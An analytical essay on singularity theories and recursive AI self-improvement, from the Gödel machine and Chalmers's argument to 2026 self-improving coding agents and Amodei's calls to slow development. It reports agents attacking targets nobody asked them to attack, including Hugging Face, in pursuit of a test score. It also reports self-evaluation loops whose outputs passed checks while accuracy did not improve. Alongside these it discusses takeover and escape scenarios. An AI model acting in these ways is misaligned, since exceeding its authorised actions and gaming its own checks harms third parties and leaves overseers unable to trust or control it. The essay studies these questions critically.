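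A model that fails at its asymptote can still be useful before then. Sandberg compares these equations to theories of gravity, which contain singularities but predict the motion of planets very well. A hyperbola might fit only a few years of AI progress but cover a huge range of capability in that time. Its asymptote would then mark a date by which growth must have stopped following the hyperbola, much as Korotayev interprets von Foerster's date for an infinite population.

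Ord suggests that progress might instead start as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the research loop would get shorter and growth would become faster than exponential. Once the loop cannot get any shorter, growth would settle into a much steeper exponential, then level off as capability nears a ceiling. Hardware, algorithms or a lack of training data could set that ceiling far below the limits of intelligence.

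Someone living through the second stage could not tell from the growth figures alone whether an asymptote lay ahead. Suppose some measure of capability grows at a rate of 10 percent a month, then 20, then 30. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would be about 1,300 times larger after a year. This growth might look hyperbolic, but the measure would never become infinite. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

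## Machines that improve themselves: the proposals and the evidence

Equations for runaway growth assume that machines can improve machines. Kurzweil and Schmidhuber both expect this but describe different routes. In Kurzweil's account, a machine combines the brain's methods with a computer's speed and ease of copying, and redesigns itself once it can do engineering as well as people.

A machine that improves itself is doing ordinary engineering at a higher speed, and engineers often make programs worse by accident. If the machine damaged the part of itself that writes programs, it might be unable to repair the mistake. Schmidhuber's best-known proposal removes this danger by letting a machine change itself only after it has proved that the change is useful.

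### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves. The program begins with four components:

- The initial problem solver deals with the outside world. It can be any existing learning method, even a poor one.
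- The utility function defines success. In Schmidhuber's main example, it is the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life.
- The axioms describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, the known facts about the environment, the utility function and the program's own starting code.
- The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code, together with a proof that switching to it now would bring higher utility than leaving the program as it is.

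With r(t) for the reward at time t and T for the end of the machine's life, the utility at time t is

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

where E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Once the searcher has found its proof, the machine runs the new code, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both. It may even replace the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement by the standard of the old one.

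The proof only has to show which choice has the higher utility, not the exact utility of either. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of one subroutine will save far more time over a long lifetime than the change takes. A machine that will run for a hundred years might also prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is "globally optimal" in a narrow sense. A machine that keeps its current program also keeps searching, and it may later find a better rewrite. If switching now is better than keeping the program, it is therefore also better than waiting for a later rewrite. The theorem assumes consistent axioms and holds only relative to the chosen utility function and the initial search method. It does not guarantee that the new program is the best possible, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

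A rewrite doesn't have to make the machine more intelligent. Schmidhuber points out that if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher and most of its other slow software. That is an improvement as measured by the machine's goal, but an intelligence explosion would need a goal that keeps rewarding greater intelligence.

### Why nobody had built one

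Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so even a machine with unlimited time must ignore some useful changes. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry anyone, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But programmers constantly adopt changes they cannot prove useful, because the changes work in tests.

Time is a more immediate problem. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries small programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of the time according to its probability, which is higher for shorter programs. If the programming language had only two instructions, a program of ten instructions would have a probability of 1/1,024. If that program needed 1,000 steps to produce the proof, the whole search would take on the order of a million steps. For a program of 100 instructions that also needed 1,000 steps,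 the search would take about 10^33 steps, or tens of millions of years on a computer performing 10^18 steps a second.

Schmidhuber calls this search optimal because the extra factor stays the same however hard the task becomes. He also expects the machine to shrink the factor by rewriting its searcher, but it would have to find the first such rewrite with the original, slow searcher.

In 2006 Schmidhuber wrote that no practical version existed yet, and that one would probably need a thoughtful choice of axioms and initial searcher. He was nevertheless optimistic. XiXiDu (2011) emailed him questions and published the exchange on the forum LessWrong as *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. Asked how likely an AI was to modify itself to massive superhuman intelligence within hours or days, Schmidhuber answered, "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his group's work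 seemed "almost there". One reader objected that a method can be optimal in Schmidhuber's sense and still take impossibly long.

### A reward for learning

A machine that develops without people also needs something to work on once nobody sets it tasks. For this Schmidhuber proposes artificial curiosity. One part of the system predicts what it will observe, and another part chooses actions. The second part earns a reward when the first gets better at predicting:

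reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

Suppose a robot is rewarded for improving its predictions and can watch either of two screens. One shows random static, and the robot's predictions are wrong half the time however long it watches, so it earns nothing. The other shows a complicated but regular pattern, and the error falls from 50 to 30 percent. The robot earns 20 points and keeps earning until it has mastered the pattern and has to look for something new. If it were rewarded for surprise alone, it would keep watching the static. Schmidhuber explains art similarly, saying that a good work connects familiar patterns in a way that is surprising at first and eventually becomes boring.

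Curiosity partly answers a challenge from Klainerman, who points out that present systems pursue objectives that people supply, and asks what objective could have led a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. Curiosity is a candidate because it applies to any subject. However, people still choose the reward rule, and nobody has shown that curiosity leads to discoveries on that scale. A curious system also improves its knowledge of the world without necessarily improving how it learns.

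### Chalmers's argument

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned the idea of an intelligence explosion into an explicit argument in *The Singularity*, an article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person in intelligence as that person is beyond a mouse.

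1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, deliberate ban or lack of interest gets in the way. Chalmers also allowed plenty of time, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

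He supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too, if necessary by simulating a brain. The second premise depends on the method engineers use. They can extend a learning program by improving the algorithm or giving it more computing power, whereas having children creates human-level intelligence but offers no way to go beyond it.

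The third premise is a version of Good's argument that states its missing assumption, which is that a gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, a hundred generations multiply intelligence almost 14,000-fold. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 22 percent above its starting level. Chalmers accepted diminishing returns as a possible obstacle, but thought deliberate prevention or a lack of motivation was more likely to stop the process.

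Schmidhuber replied in the same journal in 2012 with *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!* He argued that self-improving AI was already much further along than many philosophers and futurists knew, and urged them to study recent results instead of repeating old debates. One of his main examples was the Gödel machine, which shows that a program could in principle rewrite itself completely while still pursuing its goal. But the optimality theorem does not establish how many useful rewrites exist, how large they are or how long they take to find, and Chalmers's third premise depends on all of these.

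### Harder ideas and a missing scale

*The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, argues against the second and third premises. Walsh thought in 2016 that superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away, but he doubted that runaway self-improvement would follow. In his view, Chalmers confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition, for example, but recognising speech did not make the algorithms any better at learning, so people had to improve them. People also find it much easier to get better at one task than to become better learners in general.

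Walsh also objects that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. If successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16, the growth is exponential, but on a base-2 logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the growth is linear.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that a claim as strong as the singularity needs strong evidence, and that ideas generally become harder to find. For example, keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also points to chess, where performance has risen only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

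The Moore's law figure is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. Over those four decades, research effort doubled just over four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If chips had designed their successors, and their design ability had grown in proportion to their number of transistors, that ability would have grown faster than the difficulty of improving them. Acceleration is therefore possible even when ideas get harder to find, as Ord's equations also show.

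Thorstad's chess example concerns the other half of that condition, whether machines would become better designers in proportion. But here Walsh's point about scales supports the other side. In chess, each additional 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a straight line on the rating scale means exponential growth in the odds. Avoiding this problem requires a measure that is meaningful in itself, such as how much a better machine speeds up research.

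### Tests instead of proofs

Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving at it is least convincing for programming, because a program that writes code can work on its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this overlap in *Darwin Gödel Machine* to build a system based on Schmidhuber's design. Their program also rewrites itself, but it tests changes instead of proving that they help, because they considered such proofs impossible in practice for most changes. For example, a new tool might help one language model but hinder another.

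Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. Each round has four steps:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at test problems and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
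4. The new agent takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because a bad change may make a later good one possible. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test that uses real Python projects, up from 20 percent at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to make smaller edits, and to try a problem several times and pick the best answer.

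Zhang and colleagues tried each winning agent on the other test. The SWE-bench agent doubled the starting score on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent only raised the SWE-bench score from 20 to 24.5 percent. They also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes to later agents. That version did well at first, but its gains soon tapered off, so letting the modifying agent change helped.

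The language model stayed the same throughout, however, and the agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They improved the tools around the model, and Ord expects quick gains from such improvements to run out.

Later systems relax some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can change their own procedure for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem.

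The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from a team that includes Schmidhuber, chooses parents differently. It judges an agent by the results of all its descendants, because an agent can score well but produce poor offspring. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the team proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice the system has to estimate that value from the descendants it has already tested, so the theorem does not give it a Gödel machine's guarantees.

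Published scores have risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 53, 56.7 and 78.3 percent for other self-improving systems on parts of SWE-bench. But the systems used different language models and sets of problems, so the scores do not show which system improves itself best. A better language model can raise the score even if the self-improvement adds nothing.

### Has the improver improved?

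A rising score shows that the latest agent is better at programming problems. Recursive self-improvement also requires it to be better at producing further agents. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed 114 studies to see how often researchers test this. In 90 of them, the researchers described their own systems as recursively self-improving.

| Evidence | Studies that report it |
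|---|---|
| Testing of the final system beyond the development tasks, broadly counted | 90% of 90 |
| Testing on problems that played no part in choosing the changes | 60% of 90 |
| Two or more independently tested runs of the whole process | 22% of 90 |
| A comparison of earlier and later improvers from the same start and with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claim a better improver |

In the comparison in the last row, researchers give an early and a late version of the improver the same starting system and the same resources, then test what each produces. If the starting systems differed, the late improver might look good only because it began with a better one. The fixed-agent version of the Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests whether letting the improver change helps over a full run.

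Chen and colleagues also describe loops that went wrong unnoticed. In one, a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never managed the task it was supposed to learn. Tests can miss such errors because they detect only failures in what they measure. A proof would have prevented these errors, provided the axioms described the task correctly.

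Although there are few proper comparisons, related comparisons in most studies favoured the new method. They usually did not show whether the gain came from a better improver or a better starting point. Klainerman concludes that such systems do not come close to showing a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compares the problem to making a living cell, since chemists can produce many of the parts but cannot yet get them to sustain one another.

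### The loop inside AI companies

AI companies run a looser version of the loop, in which their models help employees build the next models. Most figures on this come from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace.

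OpenAI announced in the same month that it had achieved an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several other measurements, of how much AI helps employees. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a self-reported gain of roughly four times. Anthropic also says its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. However, people judge their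 own productivity poorly, and eight times as much code does not necessarily mean eight times as much progress.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Even a large gain in productivity does not show that AI progress could keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether growth would speed up if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Their answer depends on the product of three quantities:

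strength of the loop = return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 percent change in another. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding resources. Multiplying the last two terms cancels out the scale used to measure capability, so this test avoids Walsh's objection.

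Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and the efficiency of training algorithms have both been tripling every year. For that pace to continue without more people or chips, each tripling of efficiency would have to roughly triple research productivity. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, so each point would have to raise research productivity by roughly 15 percent. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at around 9 percent per point, which means seven points would less than double productivity.

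That suggests that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but the margin depends on uncertain figures. One estimate that the paper cites has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort achieves less, which raises the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think the feedback is getting stronger.

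An acceleration in AI progress could be temporary or narrow. If software already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double the software's speed. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without making similar progress on work that is harder to check.

The current pace of progress cannot show whether AI self-improvement is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Above 1, improvements compound over successive systems. The number could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, and progress could be fast while it was still below 1, for instance because companies were buying more chips. Neither Anthropic's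 failure to find a sustained doubling nor METR's later estimate that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at the company is therefore enough to determine whether a self-amplifying loop exists.

### Agents with an open research question

Most tests of AI's ability to do research give the system a number to improve, such as the speed of a program. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The human researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work.

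Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model usage, additional computing for experiments and full internet access. People chose the question and wrote the instructions, but the agents did all the engineering without help. Their papers received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and the original researchers clearly rejected both.

The two agents had proposed directions much like those of the human researchers. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, found no effect and presented this as a substantial result. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They had instructions to get criticism from other AI systems. Those systems found many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

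These failures matter for the second and third of Chalmers's premises. An agent that can write code but not recognise a dead end can speed up research that people direct, but it cannot yet direct that research itself. Progress would still depend on how quickly people choose questions and judge results.

The evidence is limited to two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults, so the model and software probably do not explain them. They plan a larger trial including the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

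## What each picture leads people to expect

In AI research, people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Whether they expect this to last depends partly on which idea of the singularity they have in mind. On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one (2007).

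| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so one can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds that surpass ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict it at all |
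| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | More intelligent minds can raise intelligence further, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, and superintelligence soon follows |

The three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. The event horizon school denies that anyone can predict what such machines will do, and the explosion school expects them to work at the speed of transistors, far ahead of the old trend. Those two schools also disagree, because expecting a superintelligence to keep improving itself is a prediction about its behaviour. Yudkowsky complained that people mix all three schools into "Singularity paste".

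The claim that nobody can predict anything is the weakest of the three. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its exact moves would have to play as well as it does. But a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will probably win, because he knows that winning is its goal. A superintelligence would be unpredictable in a more worrying way if people did not know its goals.

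The explosion school's strong claim therefore needs a reproduction number above 1. At 0.9, a chain that starts with one improvement dies out after about ten improvements in total. At 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117.

Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil under accelerating change, but Kurzweil also expects machines to redesign themselves, which makes his two dates hard to reconcile. If computers match people in 2029 and take over computing research, then in the simple argument from Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, computing speed doubles at ever shorter intervals and reaches a singularity within four years, by 2033. Hutter remarks that if the argument is valid, Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration rather than the usual slowdown. Diminishing returns could stretch the four years, but there is no particular reason for them to become sixteen. Anyone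 reassured by the long gap between 2029 and 2045 is assuming that progress will stay on the same smooth curve even after machines are able to speed it up.

### Four authors compared

| | Kurzweil | Schmidhuber | Vinge | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What he counts | Computing capacity, compared with human brains | Intervals between historic turning points | Computer hardware, compared with the brain | Nothing; he compares a machine with the cleverest person |
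| What happens at the threshold | Change becomes too fast for unenhanced people | The intervals shrink to zero | Superhuman intelligence makes existing models of the world useless | A machine designs better machines than people can |
| How much warning there is | About 16 years after human-level AI | Turning points about 13 years, 3 years and 10 months ahead | Little | He gives no interval |
| Who is in charge afterwards | People who have merged with machines | Many competing AIs | Superhuman minds that are not humanity's tools | People, if the machine is docile |
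| What becomes of people | Their minds grow millions of times more powerful | They play no significant role in the spread of intelligence | Unknowable, though the human era ends | Utopia or extermination |

Good is the only one of the four who leaves ordinary people in charge of machines more intelligent than themselves, provided the machines are docile. His argument gives no reason to expect docility, since we can't infer from a machine's intelligence whether it will obey people.

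Vinge also predicts more than his premise supports. Hutter quotes Vinge's 1993 forecast that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". If everything beyond the threshold is unknowable, the end of the human era is unknowable too. Klainerman traces today's warnings of human extinction to Vinge's 1983 article, but the passage Klainerman quotes is about a world that passes "far beyond our understanding". Good had named extermination as a possible outcome 24 years before that article.

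### The view from inside and outside

Kurzweil thinks the singularity will look like a break only to people who have not extended their minds. Hutter takes this difference between observers much further. He imagines a society of software minds running on ever faster computers (the insiders), watched by ordinary people in the physical world (the outsiders).

If the computers speed up the minds and their simulated surroundings equally, the insiders notice no change in their own lives but see the outside world slow down. At a million times human speed, they wait almost two years for a person outside who takes a minute to answer a question. If computing speed grew hyperbolically, an endless future for the insiders would fit into a finite time outside, and the outside world would seem to them to stop.

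At first, outsiders could record what happens and replay it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Later they could measure only general physical properties, such as heat. Hutter adds, from information theory, that efficient minds would compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. Both groups might therefore fail to observe an explosion of intelligence, because insiders would feel that life went on at its normal pace and outsiders would no longer recognize what they saw as thought.

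Hutter calls these scenarios caricatures, and real machines would probably run at many different speeds. But the argument weakens the idea that people could wait for an obvious explosion and then respond, because the process might be hardest to understand when it was most dramatic.

The danger to outsiders depends on whether the explosion is inward or outward. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient at computing, and people can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, the machines turn more and more matter into computers, so people have to compete with them for resources. Hutter expects that people could only flee, and that the expansion would eventually become too fast to escape. He thinks current growth is both inward and outward, since industry is making computers faster and making more of them.

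### Kurzweil's plan to join the machines

Kurzweil expects AI to become part of people instead of replacing them, according to *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news article from Mediafax. He expects that toward the end of this decade, the messages, photographs and videos people leave online will make it possible to simulate particular individuals realistically. He calls such a copy "You 2". He predicts that in the 2030s, links between brains and computers will bring artificial components into people's decisions.

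He still holds to these forecasts, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report from September. He also expects that by the early 2030s medicine will add at least as much life expectancy each year as people lose to ageing. Accidents would still kill people, so he does not promise immortality. He thinks a universal basic income will become more important as AI does more of the work.

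If all this happens, the question of control mostly disappears, because there is no separate machine civilization for people to lose control of. The main difficulty is that, by Kurzweil's own timetable, human-level machines arrive years before the brain links and the great expansion of the mind. During those years, the most capable minds would be machines not joined to any person. The gap could easily be longer than he expects, because a company can copy a better program to thousands of computers in a day, but doctors have to test a brain implant for safety and then fit it in one patient at a time. Kurzweil's record also suggests a longer gap, since his predictions have been more accurate for software than for hardware and biology.

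Even a timely merger might not leave people in charge for long. Hutter points out that a human brain has a limited capacity, so only the artificial part of an enhanced person can keep growing. He expects the biological part to become superfluous eventually, which he describes as "a gradual way of getting sucked into the inside world". If a mind becomes a million times more powerful, its original brain supplies about a millionth of the total. Whether the person is still in charge then depends on whether the rest of the mind shares that person's aims. Kurzweil can say that the added parts are the person, but this is true only by definition, and it would be equally true if those parts had changed what the person wanted.

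Mediafax raises the related question of who would be responsible for what digital copies did. The article also describes the most extreme danger of the nanotechnology Kurzweil is counting on, in which self-replicating robots escape control and consume living matter to build more of themselves.

The evidence for Kurzweil's trend in computer prices doesn't favour a merger of people and machines over a future in which machines continue without people. Cheap computing would make possible both powerful implants and powerful machines with no connection to anyone. The forecast that people will want the implants is about human behaviour, and the wide use of smartphones gives it some support. Kurzweil's belief that future machines will revere their biological heritage is closer to a hope than a forecast.

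### Schmidhuber's machines that leave

Schmidhuber expects people to remain outsiders as AIs spread through space. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he describes AIs that invent their own goals and improve themselves until they reach the limits of physics and computability. He writes that most of them will leave the Earth, because space is hostile to humans but suits properly designed robots, and because the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expects robot factories in the asteroid belt to copy themselves and their descendants to transform the solar system, then the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and then the rest of the reachable universe.

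Schmidhuber expects many kinds of AIs with partly conflicting goals, competing and cooperating as living things do, rather than a single AI that rules. Some will stay fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". People could try to take part by having their brains scanned and running as software, but to compete they would have to change beyond recognition. This is his counterpart to Kurzweil's merger, but it leaves much less room for anything recognizably human.

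Schmidhuber is optimistic partly because he regards human civilization as one step in the universe's path toward greater complexity. He seems to accept a future in which people play no significant role, so his optimism is not a reason to expect that people will fare well.

Schmidhuber also gives reasons to think that people will be all right. In *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, an interview for the Chinese technology outlet Jazzyear, 田 (2024) asked him whether AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. He replied that armies already use AI in cheap drones, but that AI posed no new threat to human existence at the time, and that people should fear hydrogen bombs much more. He compared making AI with having children, saying that any baby might grow up to be a murderer but that a friendly and responsible upbringing makes this much less likely. He believed AI was already helping people live longer, healthier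 and easier lives, and that its falling cost would benefit everyone, not only a few large companies.

Schmidhuber's comparison of AIs with children fits badly with his own forecast. Children inherit human instincts from their parents, and a dangerous adult cannot make a million copies of himself. More importantly, Schmidhuber expects the goals of AIs to evolve quickly, often by automatic processes and under intense competition, so a good upbringing might shape the first generation but have little influence on much later ones.

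Schmidhuber had been more pessimistic about controlling AI's goals in 2011, when he told XiXiDu that all attempts to allow only provably friendly AI "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody publishes a working recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give it goals that conflict with those of humans. Physical resources would then determine which AIs multiply, and the survivors would decide in hindsight which values were good. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered only, "Low for the next few months." One reader accepted his argument and concluded that nobody should publish the recipe. Another asked how he could expect an AI to become superintelligent within days and also expect many competing AIs, since the first one might take over before it had rivals.

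If competition favours the AIs that gather the most resources, AIs with no interest in people could still harm them. Machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, for example, could leave the Earth in darkness without wishing anyone harm. Letting sunlight through to the Earth would reduce their supply by less than a billionth, so even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them. Machines would also begin on Earth, where the nearest mines, power stations and factories are, and those that stayed could do great damage even if nearly all the others left. Hutter likewise expects competition to produce minds that seek resources and limit their hostility only where doing so serves their own interests.

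None of this follows from the Omega point alone. Yudkowsky asks that a school of thought have premises and a conclusion, not just a definition, and the Omega point is only a date on which intervals reach zero. Predicting what it means for people also requires an account of what the machines will want. Schmidhuber plausibly assumes that most AIs will want more energy and matter than the Earth can offer, but he only hopes that they will take these from elsewhere and leave the Earth alone.

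### From an event horizon to a speed limit

By late 2026, the public was using the word "singularity" even more loosely. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) advertised "views on the Singularity" from Altman, Kurzweil and others, in a collection that also covered whether AI can be good. The usual definitions of the singularity don't include consciousness or goodness.

Musk's and Altman's remarks about an event horizon in 2025 imply more definitely that there is no turning back, because nothing that crosses a horizon can return. Altman made his in an essay titled "The Gentle Singularity", and added that "the takeoff has started". A gentle start is compatible with having passed the point of no return, since an astronaut who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. Klainerman takes the horizon to mean the arrival of a system that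 can improve itself without human help, and doubts that anyone has built one.

In September 2026, Altman and Musk both supported a call to slow down. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes Altman as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and Musk as writing, "Dario is right." Agreeing on a safe speed makes little sense after passing a point of no return, so they had either changed their minds or used the metaphor loosely. Hutter's version leaves slightly more room for choice. His spaceship is still just outside the horizon and could escape in principle, but its engines are too weak. He was describing how hard it is to resist technology and market forces.

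The call came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and warned that this "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He was also concerned that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. The incident also bears on Schmidhuber's hopes, because the agents did harm in pursuit of a test score, without apparent hostility to people.

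Amodei and Kurzweil draw opposite lessons from similar growth. Kurzweil takes steady exponential growth to show that progress is on schedule. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quotes Amodei as calling this growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down". The growth curve can't settle their disagreement, because it measures what machines can do, not how well people control them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. This is close to Kurzweil's idea of change too fast to follow, but Amodei applies it to governments and thinks it is already happening.

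In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the danger depends on what developers and governments do. He considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. The Straits Times reports that the delay could grow over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

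A waiting period puts a minimum on what Ord calls the generation time. If every developer observed it, there could be no vertical asymptote, but growth could still be very fast. With a 14-day wait and no other delay, 26 generations would fit into a year. If each doubled some measure of capability, that measure would grow about 67 million-fold. A three-month wait would allow four generations and a sixteenfold gain. In practice, training takes much longer than 14 days, so the wait adds only a little to each generation, and Anthropic can keep using the previous model for research in the meantime.

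The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow down to 50 when the only safe course was to stop. After the second essay, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so waiting 14 days each time would add 84 days. In his September essay, Amodei wrote of gaining "even an extra year or two" for safety research. To gain that much over six generations by waiting alone, Anthropic would have to wait two to four months each time.
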